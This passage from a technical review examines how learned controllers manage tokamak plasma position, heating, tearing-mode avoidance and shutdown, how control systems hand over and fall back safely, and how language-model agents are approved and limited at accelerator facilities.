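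On the device, the policy controlled the vertical position in more than ten discharges, and Xing and colleagues report stable control throughout the chosen windows. They don't say whether this version included the integral term. For seven shots, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. The mean absolute error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven. If each controller were equally likely to use less voltage in any given shot, the probability of this result would be 1 in 128. But the policy always took over a plasma that PID had already settled, so the order may account for some of the difference.

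The shots in this comparison were also fairly easy. Xing and colleagues developed the policy because the existing PID controller often leaves divertor plasmas oscillating by about 5 centimetres. Here the PID errors were a few millimetres, so most of these seven plasmas were not oscillating like that. The windows add up to 0.7 seconds, far too little to tell whether the policy would reduce the machine's high disruption rate.

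In shot 20177 the policy kept control for 200 milliseconds. The plasma stayed close to its target for the first half of that time. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more strongly because the policy had trained on a plasma that responded differently. The plasma moved a long way after the policy's window ended, but the reported figures exclude that movement. In a different shot, an LQR controller, which uses no reinforcement learning, held the plasma for 600 milliseconds, including part of the rise in current, with a standard deviation of 0.62 centimetres. The two shots are not directly comparable.

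### Current and radial position on EXL-50U

In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to regulate the plasma current and the plasma's distance from the machine's axis. The fast vertical coils stayed under PID control because the policy could not respond quickly enough for them. Training used a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid ring, and took only 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card.

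In its longest reported shot, the policy controlled a limiter plasma for 650 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues compared 300 milliseconds of that shot with the same period of a similar PID shot. The average radial error was 5 millimetres for the policy and 16 for PID. The average current error was almost the same, at 5.9 kiloamperes for the policy and 5.8 for PID, but the largest current error was 32 kiloamperes for the policy and 19 for PID.

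The policy also relied more on the pair of coils that best controls radial position, reduced the current in the pair that mainly controls vertical position, and left two pairs of shaping coils almost unused. The reward didn't include shape, so this resembles the TCV policy that made its plasma rounder. Guo and colleagues warn that the new distribution of currents may leave less margin against vertical instability in high-performance plasmas.

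Guo and colleagues ran more than ten discharges, some with divertor plasmas, and found that the policy trained on limiter plasmas could not fully sustain the divertor ones. The training model treated the plasma as a rigid ring, which can't change shape or form an X-point, so it left out the physics that matters most for divertor plasmas. The policy also has no hard limits on coil currents or plasma states, and they say it needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock to protect the device.

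## Adjusting plasma heating and avoiding instabilities

A tokamak can lose its plasma to an internal instability even when the plasma has the right shape. The heating systems largely set the plasma's pressure. Higher pressure gives more fusion power but leaves less margin before an instability starts, so a heating controller has to balance fusion power against stability.

### Pressure and tearing modes

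Physicists usually quote the pressure in normalized form,

β_N = β a B / I_p,

where β is the plasma pressure as a percentage of the magnetic pressure, a the plasma's minor radius in metres, B the magnetic field in tesla and I_p the plasma current in millions of amperes. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, use a measure of fusion gain that is proportional to β_N / q₉₅², where q₉₅ is the edge safety factor. Raising β_N from 1.7 to 2.3 increases this measure by 35%, and lowering q₉₅ from 4 to 3 increases it by 78%. Both changes also make a tearing mode more likely.

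Magnetic field lines in a tokamak lie on nested surfaces. The safety factor q of a surface is the number of times a line circles the machine the long way for each turn the short way. Where q is a ratio of small whole numbers, such as 2/1, the lines close on themselves. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, lines on such a surface can break and reconnect into closed loops called magnetic islands. A growing chain of islands is a tearing mode. Heat crosses an island quickly, so the pressure inside evens out. Part of the plasma's current, called the bootstrap current, is driven by the pressure gradient. Evening out the pressure removes this current from the island, which makes the island grow further. If the islands stop rotating and lock to the vessel wall, a disruption often follows.

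Heating beams raise the pressure, which usually increases the risk of instability, but they can also make the plasma rotate around the ring, which reduces that risk. Microwave sources called gyrotrons heat electrons in a narrow layer and, at the right angle, drive a current there. Bardóczi, La Haye and colleagues (2023), in *Direct preemptive stabilization of neoclassical tearing modes by electron cyclotron current drive*, used gyrotrons in this way to prevent 2/1 tearing modes on DIII-D. Their results strongly suggest that the microwaves worked by replacing the missing bootstrap current.

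ITER's baseline scenario, its main plan for producing fusion power, has a q₉₅ of about 3 and weak rotation. Under these conditions, a tearing mode can end the discharge before a controller can suppress it, so Seo and colleagues aimed to prevent the mode from starting.

### Putting the tearing risk into the reward

Seo and colleagues first trained a neural network on DIII-D data to predict β_N and the tearing risk 25 milliseconds ahead. The risk, T, is a number between 0 and 1. The network then served as the training environment for a policy with the reward

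R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where k is the highest risk that still earns a positive reward. With k = 0.5 and β_N = 2.2, a predicted risk of 0.49 earns 2.2 and a risk of 0.51 earns −0.01. The policy therefore learns to keep the risk below k first and to raise the pressure second.

Each training step started from a randomly chosen set of recorded profiles and ended after a single prediction. On DIII-D, the policy set targets for the total beam power and the plasma's upper triangularity. Conventional controllers turned these targets into commands for the eight beams and the magnet coils, and kept q₉₅ near 3 and the beams' torque low.

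The paper describes two comparison shots and four that the policy controlled. The flat-top is the part of a shot in which the plasma current stays constant.

| Shot | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β_N target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, β_N target 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
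| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | Reached the planned end of the flat-top |
| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | Reached the planned end of the flat-top |
| 193282 | Policy, plus 1.8 MW of microwaves | Plasma current control failed at 3.1 s; disrupted early |

The most cautious policy kept cutting the beam power until it reached a fixed lower limit, set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Training had not included this limit. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds of warning, but the policy failed because it could not cut the power further. Seo and colleagues attribute the loss of current control in shot 193282 to a fault unrelated to the policy.

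They also report that every shot but one disrupted before the policy came into use, and only two did afterwards. The "before" group includes shots in which a tearing mode started before the policy took over, so the comparison is biased in the policy's favour. Shot 193280 reached a higher pressure than the stable reference, but an ordinary controller with a fixed target between 1.7 and 2.3 might have done so too, and the reference shots don't test this.

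After the experiment, the team calculated that the risk in shot 193280 had stayed just below 0.5. They used the same predictor to train the policy, so the plasma's survival is stronger evidence. An earlier DIII-D controller had simply switched the beam power according to predicted risk. Seo and colleagues' shot reached a higher fusion gain than a shot from that work, but it also had a lower q₉₅ and less torque, so the two shots don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

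Physicists have also avoided the tearing instability by choosing plasma conditions that prevent it. *Tearing Stable Stationary ITER Baseline Operation in DIII-D* describes reproducible plasmas with ITER's baseline parameters and no tearing. It identifies the root cause of the 2/1 tearing mode as too little difference in rotation between the plasma's core and edge. An operator who can keep that difference large enough may not need a controller that constantly adjusts the beams.

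### Moving microwave sources as the risk rises

A later DIII-D controller leaves the beams alone and moves the microwaves. Its predictor is a survival model, a type of model that medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients will live. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained it on 6,050 DIII-D shots, of which 1,476 had tearing modes. From 42 numbers describing the present plasma, x, the model estimates S(h | x), the probability that no tearing mode starts within the next h milliseconds. The risk is then

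risk = 1 − S(h | x).

A shot without a tearing mode still helps train the model, because it shows that the plasma went at least that long without one. In tests that paired a plasma about to develop a tearing mode with one that was not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first in about 85% of pairs.

At a 20% threshold, most of the correct warnings came more than 500 milliseconds before the mode began. The team needed roughly 200 milliseconds to redirect the microwaves and let the plasma respond. In one of the experiments, the model gave about 200 milliseconds of warning, according to Farre-Kaga, who is quoted in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026).

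The control rule involves no learning. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, all the sources normally drive current away from the plasma's centre, as this type of plasma needs. When the risk passes 10%, the first source switches to the q = 2 surface, where the 2/1 mode would form. At 20% the second source switches, and so on. The software smooths the risk over time so a single bad reading doesn't send a mirror to the wrong place.

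The experiment consisted of 11 shots (199597 to 199607) in a high-pressure scenario prone to tearing modes. Shot 199597 ran without control and developed a tearing mode at 2.7 seconds, after the predicted risk began rising at about 2.3 seconds. Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that the controller then prevented tearing in the last three shots, under the same unstable conditions. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues add in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that they held every other actuator constant. The uncontrolled comparison is mainly a single shot.

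Farre-Kaga and colleagues count nine of the 11 predictions as correct. The two misses, shots 199602 and 199603, had a lower plasma current, and a different instability triggered their tearing modes. The nine successes include the three controlled shots, where the model predicted a tearing mode and none appeared. In each of these, the controller may have prevented the mode or the prediction may have been a false alarm, and only repeating the shot without control could show which. Excluding these three shots, six of the eight predictions were correct.

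The paper also examines which inputs drove the predictions. Hot electrons in the core raised the predicted risk most, and fast core rotation lowered it. In one controlled shot, the extra current at the q = 2 surface and a fall in density each lowered the predicted risk slightly. These results describe what the model learned and may not fully explain the instability.

### Bayesian optimization between shots

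Eight of these 11 shots also appear as tests of a different method in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Capone and colleagues, 2025), which used Bayesian optimization before each shot to choose where to aim the microwaves. Earlier work on DIII-D's beams was done only in simulation. *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Nuclear Fusion* (2020) chose beam settings for simulated versions of eight shots that had developed tearing instabilities, using a reward that combined pressure and stability.

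The new method describes the microwave heating by the centre, width and height of a bell curve. It chooses a setting in four steps:

1. A neural network trained on about 15,000 archived shots simulates the next shot and predicts when it will tear.
2. A Gaussian process takes this prediction as its prior mean and corrects it using 125 similar archived shots and the results of the day so far.
3. The upper-confidence-bound rule picks the heating curve for the planned pressure.
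4. After the shot, the team adds the measured time to tearing, along with the heating curve the plasma actually received, since sources can fail or miss their aim.

The neural network would need far more data than a single day provides, whereas the Gaussian process can learn from each shot in the few minutes before the next one. In a test on 281 archived shots, Bayesian optimization without the network's prediction needed more than 500 steps to settle on good choices.

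Sonker and colleagues counted four of the eight DIII-D shots as free of tearing. Of 61 similar archived shots, in which people had chosen the microwave settings, 47 tore. The new shots ran for an average of 3.3 seconds before tearing or ending, compared with 2.4 seconds for the archived shots. If each new shot had the archive's 77% chance of tearing, four or more of the eight would still have avoided it by chance about 9% of the time. Sonker and colleagues acknowledge that eight shots are too few for statistical significance.

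The two papers disagree about which shots tore:

| Shot | Farre-Kaga and colleagues | Sonker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 199599 | Unstable, as predicted | Stable for 4.6 s |
| 199605 | Tearing prevented by the controller | Tore at 1.5 s |
| 199606 | Tearing prevented by the controller | Tore at 3.5 s |
| 199607 | Tearing prevented by the controller | Stable for 3.7 s |

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard these modes are to identify. Sonker and colleagues describe the mode in 199606 as appearing very late, just before the planned drop in heating, with little loss of pressure. Even 199607 is not entirely clear. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026), which analyses fluctuations in the plasma's microwave emission, flags renewed tearing activity there at 3.4 seconds.

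The evidence for the risk-based controller depends heavily on the labels. At a 77% tearing rate, three shots would all be clean by luck about 1% of the time, but at least one would be clean 54% of the time.

The papers also differ on what the team changed. Sonker and colleagues report that the microwave angles stayed fixed during each shot and that all other settings were identical. Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that the mirrors moved in the last three shots, that two earlier shots used extra microwave power and that two more used a lower plasma current. The papers have five authors in common, so they probably describe parts of the same experiment. Perhaps the optimizer chose the initial aim and the risk-based controller then changed it. If so, the last three shots tested both methods together and don't show what either achieved alone.

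### What false and missed alarms cost

A missed alarm can cost the rest of the shot. The cost of a false alarm depends on the response, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a tearing mode costs 50 units of lost experiment, redirecting the microwaves costs 4 and cutting the beam power costs 20. Assume that either response always works if the warning comes in time. A low threshold catches 90% of the modes but raises a false alarm in 40% of the quiet shots. A high threshold catches 60%, with false alarms in 10%. The total costs over 100 shots are:

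| Response | Shots that would tear | No controller | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect microwaves | 20 | 1,000 | 300 | 480 |
| Cut beam power | 20 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Redirect microwaves | 80 | 4,000 | 720 | 1,800 |

In the first row, the predictor catches 18 of the 20 modes at the low threshold and raises 32 false alarms. The 50 responses add a penalty of 200 units, and the two missed modes add 100. When each response carries the higher penalty, the same predictor at the same threshold does worse than no controller. If a missed mode could damage the machine, its penalty would be far more than 50 units, and the low threshold would be the best choice in every row.

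The DIII-D rule further reduces the effect of false alarms by moving one source at a time. A false alarm at 12% risk diverts only one source, while the others keep driving the current that the scenario requires. In a 2025 conference abstract, Rothstein, Farre Kaga and Kim say that the controller targets the vulnerable surface only when the risk is high, to save microwave power for other tasks.

A simpler option is to aim some microwaves at the q = 2 surface all the time. Suppose this always prevents tearing and carries a penalty of 6 units per shot, or 600 over 100 shots. The predictor with a low threshold has a lower total penalty if 20 of the 100 shots would otherwise tear, but constant aiming has a lower total if 80 would. The second case is close to the 77% tearing rate for this scenario in the DIII-D archive. The real penalties are unknown, but a fair test of the predictor on DIII-D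 should include shots with constant aiming.

A correct warning can also come too late, because the mirrors that aim the heating take time to turn. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mirrors turn at about 5 degrees per 100 milliseconds. That moves the heated layer by about 0.075 on a scale from 0 at the plasma's centre to 1 at its edge. A move of 0.15 therefore takes about 200 milliseconds, before the plasma responds.

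The same paper describes an optimizer that adjusts all the microwave sources together. A surrogate model predicts where each source would deposit its power at a range of mirror angles. The model was trained on 2.2 million runs of a ray-tracing code that takes about 75 milliseconds to calculate a full heating profile. A genetic algorithm then combines and randomly alters candidate settings until the total heating is close to the target. The optimizer can also switch sources on and off rapidly, so that a 1-megawatt source running half the time delivers an average of 0.5 megawatts. In a DIII-D experiment, it kept working when sources failed and when the plasma changed substantially. The optimizer makes the microwaves more likely to reach the intended layer, but they would still arrive at the wrong time if the risk estimate were wrong.

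### Pressure and profile control

Another DIII-D experiment gave a reinforcement learning controller full control of the heating. Every 50 milliseconds, it set the total microwave power and the power of the beams aimed at the centre and off-centre, within fixed limits. It had to follow a pressure target and create an internal transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma that heat crosses slowly. One network assessed the barrier and selected one of three others to set the heating. The team trained the controller in the RAPTOR simulator. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* shows measurements from a single shot, 204975, and gives neither the total number of shots nor a comparison without the controller. The results show that the controller can run the heating, but not that it does so better than existing methods.

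The same paper reports predictive control of the density and rotation profiles. A neural network compresses the profiles into about ten numbers, z, chosen so that their changes are roughly linear. In general form,

z_(t+1) = A z_t + B u_t,

where u stands for the beam power and torque, the microwave power and the gas flow. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller calculates the commands that should bring z closest to its target over the next few steps. Actuator limits enter this calculation directly, whereas a trained policy normally needs separate limits on its output. The paper describes the control as accurate at all 33 points of each profile, but it gives no error figures, shot count or uncontrolled comparison.

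The rotation policy that Sonker and colleagues trained on archived shots uses the same four actuators. Beam torque mainly speeds up the core. Gas adds slow particles at the edge, and the slowing spreads inwards. Microwaves tend to lower the density, which speeds up the plasma from about halfway out. No single actuator can set the whole profile, so a controller has to coordinate them. During training, the team took target profiles from other shots in the same session, so the machine could probably reach them.

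Sometimes only the measurement needs a learned model. DIII-D researchers trained a network to detect waves driven by fast particles, then used ordinary proportional control, whose single gain operators can tune themselves, to adjust the beam power. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* gives no shot count for this controller either, and no comparison with shots run without it.

### Designing the shutdown

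Every shot has to end, and the ramp-down, when the current falls, is one of its riskier phases. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, note that most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign at JET happened during shutdown. One reason is the density limit. Physicists track it with the Greenwald fraction,

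f = n π a² / I_p,

where n is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, and disruptions become likely as f approaches 1. If f is 0.9 at 140 kiloamperes and the current falls to 100 before the density or size changes, f rises to 1.26. A slower ramp gives particles time to leave but keeps more energy in the plasma for longer.

An earlier DIII-D experiment used Bayesian optimization to adjust three ramp-down settings. According to Wang and colleagues, it reduced the current left when the plasma ended, but all the reported shots were at low performance. For TCV, Wang's team instead trained a dynamics model on 311 past ramp-downs. Only five of these were from high-performance plasmas, and all five were incomplete. The model needed relatively little data because it includes equations for the balance of energy and particles. Neural networks fill in terms that are hard to calculate,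 and one of these networks can correct the predicted confinement by at most 25%.

The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second. The team used reinforcement learning in the model to plan how the current, beam power, elongation and minor radius should change to bring the current below 40 kiloamperes and the stored energy below 0.5 kilojoules without a disruption. They programmed the result into TCV before the shot, so the policy did not react to the live plasma.

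| Shots | Ramp-down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Existing design, from 140 kA | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First learned design | Reached both goals, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Learned design | Used to trace an old software fault in shape control |
| 81751 | Learned design, fault fixed | Vertical displacement event |
| 81830 | Retrained to allow for position errors | Ended at low current and energy |
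| 82875, 82876 | Retrained again | Below 40 kA, no disruption |
| 82877, 82878 | Learned design, from 170 kA | Below 40 kA, no disruption |

In shot 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, and the growth rate of the vertical instability rose about tenfold. The team added random gap errors to the training, and the new design shrank the plasma less, which kept it closer to the stabilizing outer wall. Shot 82875 had similar gap errors but no such jump in growth rate, even though its plasma was more elongated.

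Wang and colleagues compared the learned ramp-downs with earlier high-performance shots. The stored energy at the end was significantly lower (p = 0.002), whether or not they counted the two shots spent on the software fault. The current was significantly lower only when they excluded those two shots (p = 0.024, compared with p = 0.12 when they included them). They advise caution because there were few shots and TCV changes from day to day.

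The shots at 170 kiloamperes were a harder test because TCV had no earlier ramp-downs from such a plasma and the team recorded its predictions beforehand. In shot 82878, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range, and the energy and density predictions were accurate, but the plasma strayed from its planned shape and left the high-confinement state earlier than predicted. Shot 82877 strayed further because a heating beam failed and a tearing mode was already present when the ramp-down began. The model included neither, but the plasma still ended without a disruption.

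The optimized ramp-downs were fairly simple. In the later designs, the current started to fall at once, whereas the existing design held it constant while the beam power came down. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fast simulator was probably the key factor, and that a human expert with access to it might have found similar ramp-downs.

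## Handing control to the algorithm and taking it back

At TCV, the team programmed each learned ramp-down into the control system before the shot, so no controller had to take over a running plasma. Most learned controllers do take over, from an operator or from a conventional controller, and something has to replace them when they stop. The handover has five steps:

1. People choose the goal and the settings that the controller may change.
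2. Before takeover, software checks the measurements, and staff make sure that nothing else is commanding the same hardware.
3. During control, limits outside the learned model restrict every command.
4. A timer, a fault, an interlock or a person ends the controller's turn.
5. Another controller takes over, or the machine goes into a state that is safe without one.

### Who sets the goal

DIII-D's framework for this procedure is called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). It runs inside the plasma control system, and the DIII-D controllers that moved the microwaves and adjusted pressure and profiles all ran in it. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* sorts control algorithms into three levels. Level 1 converts a requested coil current into a power-supply voltage. Level 2 converts a request for total beam power into on-off patterns for individual beams, and it can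 reject a request that exceeds its configured limits. Level 3, which includes PACMAN, computes what to request to reach a goal such as a pressure target.

The levels follow the division of labour in a tokamak control room. Engineers are responsible for the hardware, physics operators run it, and experimenters ask the operators for the plasma they want. A level 2 algorithm can reject a request from PACMAN, much as a physics operator can tell an experimenter that a plasma cannot be achieved.

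People choose the targets and limits, but they react too slowly to supervise individual commands. Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's designers, told gHale that a focused operator responds in seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. If an operator needs two seconds to notice a problem and react, PACMAN will have completed about 100 cycles by then.

### Checking measurements and commands

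PACMAN divides each cycle among four blocks, and data flows only forward through them:

- The input block gathers the measurements and flags faulty ones.
- The model block runs the learned models, and conventional ones where needed.
- The controller block turns the models' outputs into commands.
- The output block handles conflicts, limits the commands and passes them to level 2.

Models can't exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers. If one model needs another's output, engineers have to build the two as a single model. This rule prevents one model from waiting for another, and it puts the error checks at the boundaries between blocks, where a fault is easier to trace.

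The input block checks, for example, whether the magnetic reconstruction converged, whether a temperature profile is above zero and whether the latest reading is too old. If an essential measurement fails a check, the model that needs it does not run in that cycle, and any controller that depends on that model computes no command. Staff also see which signals failed, so they can fix them before the next shot.

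Such checks catch missing or impossible readings but not plausible wrong ones. In the simulated test by Choi and colleagues, an energy reading that was 50 megajoules too low led the policy to overheat the plasma by about 18%. That reading was recent and above zero, so it would have passed the checks.

PACMAN's output block clamps every command between a minimum and a maximum. These limits apply to gas-valve voltages, beam and microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in the coils that add small ripples to the magnetic field. Users set the limits, according to ANS's *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Lower levels of the control system already enforce many of the same limits, and PACMAN repeats them as a second safeguard.

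*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* overstates the protection that clamps provide when it presents them as a guarantee that no bad command will be executed. A clamp limits each command separately, so it can let through a harmful combination, or a beam power that is within range but wrong for the present plasma. A clamp can also make the controller it restricts fail. The most cautious of Seo and colleagues' tearing policies lost its plasma after the beam power reached a lower limit that had not been included in training. Engineers can reduce this risk by including the clamps in the training simulator and raising an alarm when a command stays at its limit.

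When two controllers send conflicting commands to an actuator, the output block sends neither and informs the operators. The paper calls this approach naive. Suppose the beams are running at 8 megawatts, one controller requests 5 to avoid a tearing mode, and another requests 6 to reduce waves driven by fast particles. Both requests would lower the power, but under a strict reading of the rule the beams receive no new command. The designers suggest a later version in which one controller sets a base level and another adds a small correction.

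Engineers can test part of the control system without relying on the model. One PACMAN model predicts sudden bursts of energy from the plasma's edge and passes its prediction to a separate controller. To test the connections and the controller's response, the team can replace the prediction with its own signal. This test doesn't measure the prediction's accuracy.

Such tests matter more as models change more often. Rothstein says the first PACMAN model took months to install and the second took a couple of days, and he describes installing a model one week and a retrained version the next. A retrained network can behave differently even if its input and output variables are unchanged, so it needs the same checks as a new controller.

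### When sending nothing is dangerous

PACMAN sends no command when there is bad data or a conflict. The paper warns that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". It doesn't specify whether an actuator that receives no command keeps its last value or returns to a default, which would matter a great deal in a long outage.

The faster the plasma changes, the less time a controller can safely go without sending a command. At the growth rate of the rounder TCV plasma, 150 per second, a vertical displacement grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, in one 20-millisecond cycle, so 1 millimetre becomes 2 centimetres. The PACMAN paper therefore rules the framework out for vertical displacement events and leaves them to faster controllers. Temperature and rotation profiles change over a hundred milliseconds or more, so one missed cycle hardly matters. But if the sensor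 is out for half a second, the controller misses 25 cycles, and a tearing mode may start in that time.

Sensor faults may also cluster when the controller is most needed. A magnetic reconstruction, for example, is probably more likely to fail when the plasma is moving quickly or has an unusual shape. The faults before the 2004 accident at CERN's SPS clustered in the same way, because the beam was causing them.

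A tokamak team has roughly four fallbacks, each of which sacrifices more of the planned experiment than the one before. The control system can hold the last command, return control to a conventional controller, begin a planned ramp-down, or inject gas to end the discharge at once. Holding the last command works for a short gap. A conventional controller helps only if it doesn't depend on the sensor that failed. PACMAN has no automatic ramp-down yet, but its designers list one as a possible future default.

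On an accelerator, the protection system can often stop the beam as its first response. A dump or a block near the source removes the beam quickly, and the magnets can stay as they are. Even then, the order of actions matters, as the SPS accident showed. At Injector 2, the added software tries to restore the last valid setting before it takes control away from the agent. Stopping the beam also causes downtime. At the Advanced Light Source (ALS), an X-ray source in Berkeley, California, an interruption usually lasts at least 30 minutes, and sometimes several hours, for more than 40 beamlines.

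A tokamak has no equivalent of a beam dump. If control stops, much of the plasma's energy can end up in the wall. The control system has to lower the current and the stored energy while still holding the plasma's shape and position, so a shutdown needs working sensors and actuators, and a plan that suits the plasma at the moment of the fault. One of the TCV ramp-downs ended without a disruption even though a heating beam had failed and a tearing mode was already present. A team that wants to use ramp-down as an automatic fallback would need many more tests from such bad starting points.

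### Putting the settings back

After an optimizer stops, an accelerator keeps the last settings it received. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned scanning tool that saves the adjustable settings before a scan and restores them at the end. Because of hysteresis, the magnetic fields can still differ after the settings are restored, so operators should also check that the beam has returned to its earlier state.

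Miceli and colleagues also want each automation to have clear alarms, and a primary and a secondary owner who respond when it fails. A central display would show how each model is performing and let staff pause or resume it. Before a model goes into use, the machine experts and the operations department would agree on what it should do. These are mostly recommendations. Beam scans with online optimization at Fermilab have largely stayed in development, supervised by system experts.

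### Taking over late in a shot

DIII-D's control system lets a learned policy replace the standard shape controller mid-discharge. Subbotin and colleagues tested their magnetic policies at the end of discharges, when the main experiment had usually collected its data, so that a failed test would do little to disrupt other scientific programmes. They kept the fast vertical loop on as a backup throughout the first test, which lasted half a second, and switched it off only partway through the longer second test.

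Late takeover makes sense on a shared machine, but it leaves several things untested. The policy never has to start the plasma or raise its current. It takes over after the standard controller has settled the plasma, as the learned controller on EXL-50U did. The test also includes only plasmas that survived until the takeover. On EXL-50U, 38% of the reviewed discharges disrupted, so a late test window would exclude many of the most difficult cases. If the policy keeps control until the discharge ends, nobody tests the return to the standard controller.

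The return can be the hardest part. On HL-3, plasmas often disrupted after the PID controller took over again in the first campaign but not in the second, which had a longer changeover (30 milliseconds instead of 10) and a more mature vertical control system. During a gradual changeover, the control system can blend the two controllers' voltages:

V = (1 − w) V_old + w V_new,

where w rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the two controllers ask for voltages 300 volts apart. A steady changeover in 10 milliseconds moves the voltage by 30 volts per millisecond, which is more than the 20 that HL-3's software allowed for the policy. Over 30 milliseconds, the rate is only 10.

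A PID controller can also cause a jump when it takes back control, because its output depends on a running sum of past errors. If it keeps adding to that sum while the policy is in control, a steady offset of 5 millimetres for 400 milliseconds adds 2 millimetre-seconds. The PID controller then starts with a large correction for errors that built up while it wasn't in control. Control engineers usually prevent this by freezing the sum, or by resetting it so that the PID controller's first command matches the policy's last one.

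A fuller test would use shots dedicated to the new controller, start with low-current plasmas and return control at several moments. It would also trigger the fallback on purpose.

### What operators see and decide

Tuning an accelerator leaves more time for human judgement than controlling a plasma. When a trial takes half a minute, an operator can approve each one before it reaches the machine. Approval helps only if the operator can see something to judge, such as the predicted losses or the size of the change. The live safe-set plots at the Paul Scherrer Institute are one such display.

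People can also judge the results. *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment with the Optometrist Algorithm* (Baltz, Trask and colleagues, 2017) describes doing this on C-2U, a fusion machine at the company Tri Alpha Energy in California. Unlike a tokamak, C-2U held a field-reversed configuration, a compact plasma whose own current reverses the magnetic field near its centre. The team found no single number that captured both the quality of the plasma and the limits of the equipment, so ordinary Bayesian optimization would have had no good objective.

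The Optometrist algorithm randomly changes the machine's settings, then shows an operator two alternatives and their results, much as an optometrist offers a patient two lenses. The operator picks the better one, and the search continues from there. On C-2U this led to an unexpected operating regime in which the plasma's energy loss rate fell by more than half, while its total energy and ion temperature rose.

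The operator chooses between two settings after both have run, so the choice guides the search but does not prevent a harmful trial. Separate limits are still needed to prevent one. Each choice also shows only which setting was better, whereas a numerical objective shows by how much. The method is most useful when an expert can recognise a good plasma but can't write down a formula for its quality.

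### Language-model agents at the Advanced Light Source

Some laboratories now let staff make requests in ordinary language, which a language-model agent turns into steps such as searching archived data, writing a program or changing a setting. *GAIA* (2024) describes an early prototype from DESY, the German laboratory that runs the ARES accelerator. The prototype can search the electronic logbook and write Python scripts for the machine's control software.

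The ALS went further by having its Accelerator Assistant run an experiment on the storage ring (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*). A user asked it to find the range each undulator's gap had covered in the past three days, then sweep each gap through that range and back while measuring the beam's height. The assistant identified the right control channels, retrieved the archived data, wrote and ran the scan program, and plotted the results. The plots showed no significant difference in beam height between the two directions of the sweep, as the team had expected.

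The assistant writes a complete plan before it acts. It reads and analyses data by default, and the ALS requires an operator to approve all write access to the control system. Osprey, the underlying software, lets operators approve, edit or reject individual steps (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). It also lets users change the approval settings during a session, so safety depends on how a laboratory configures this feature.

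A single step can contain many actions. The request specified 30 gap settings in each direction, with 5 seconds for the undulator to settle and 1 second of measurements at each setting, or 60 changes over about 6 minutes per undulator. The whole measurement took about an hour, which suggests around ten undulators and 600 changes. An operator who approves the scan program approves all of those changes at once, and so has to judge the code and its limits rather than each movement.

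Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which they call a speedup of two orders of magnitude. The estimate is based on one task, without a timed comparison. They report that the safety constraints held, but don't say how many requests failed or how many plans operators corrected or rejected.

### Errors in finding the right control

The best error figures concern a narrower task, finding the control channel that a request refers to. The ALS has more than 230,000 channels, and 40 years of changes have left their names inconsistent. Hellert, Agladze and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Control Signals*, tested several search methods on questions written by experts:

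| Control system | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser at UC Santa Barbara, about 300 channels | 30 | Over 90% exactly right |
| The type used at DESY and the European XFEL | 60 | 58 correct |
| ALS, about 10,000 key channels | 104 | 93% average accuracy |

An earlier ALS version searched the raw channel database directly. It made many overlapping searches, took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about a dollar per question, so the team judged it unsuitable for regular use. The later version searches an organised list of the 10,000 key channels instead.

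An agent that finds the right channel 93% of the time will find all the channels for a five-channel task only about 70% of the time, if the errors are independent. The search tools can rule out channels that don't exist, but the agent may still choose a real channel that is wrong. It might control a neighbouring magnet, or report a value when the user wanted to set one. Limits on each channel won't catch the mistake if the new value is within the wrong channel's limits. These tests used 2025 models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so current models may do better. The tests only involved looking up channels, so they didn't measure how often an operator would notice a wrong one.

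### Limits on what an agent may write

The Advanced Photon Source (APS) near Chicago now uses Osprey on its accelerator too. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety system. Instructions in a prompt don't count as a safety limit, because the model may misread them. They want the limits in the hardware or control software, where they apply to every command, whichever program sends it. They also suggest a gateway between the agent and the control system that lets the agent read by default but write only to named channels.

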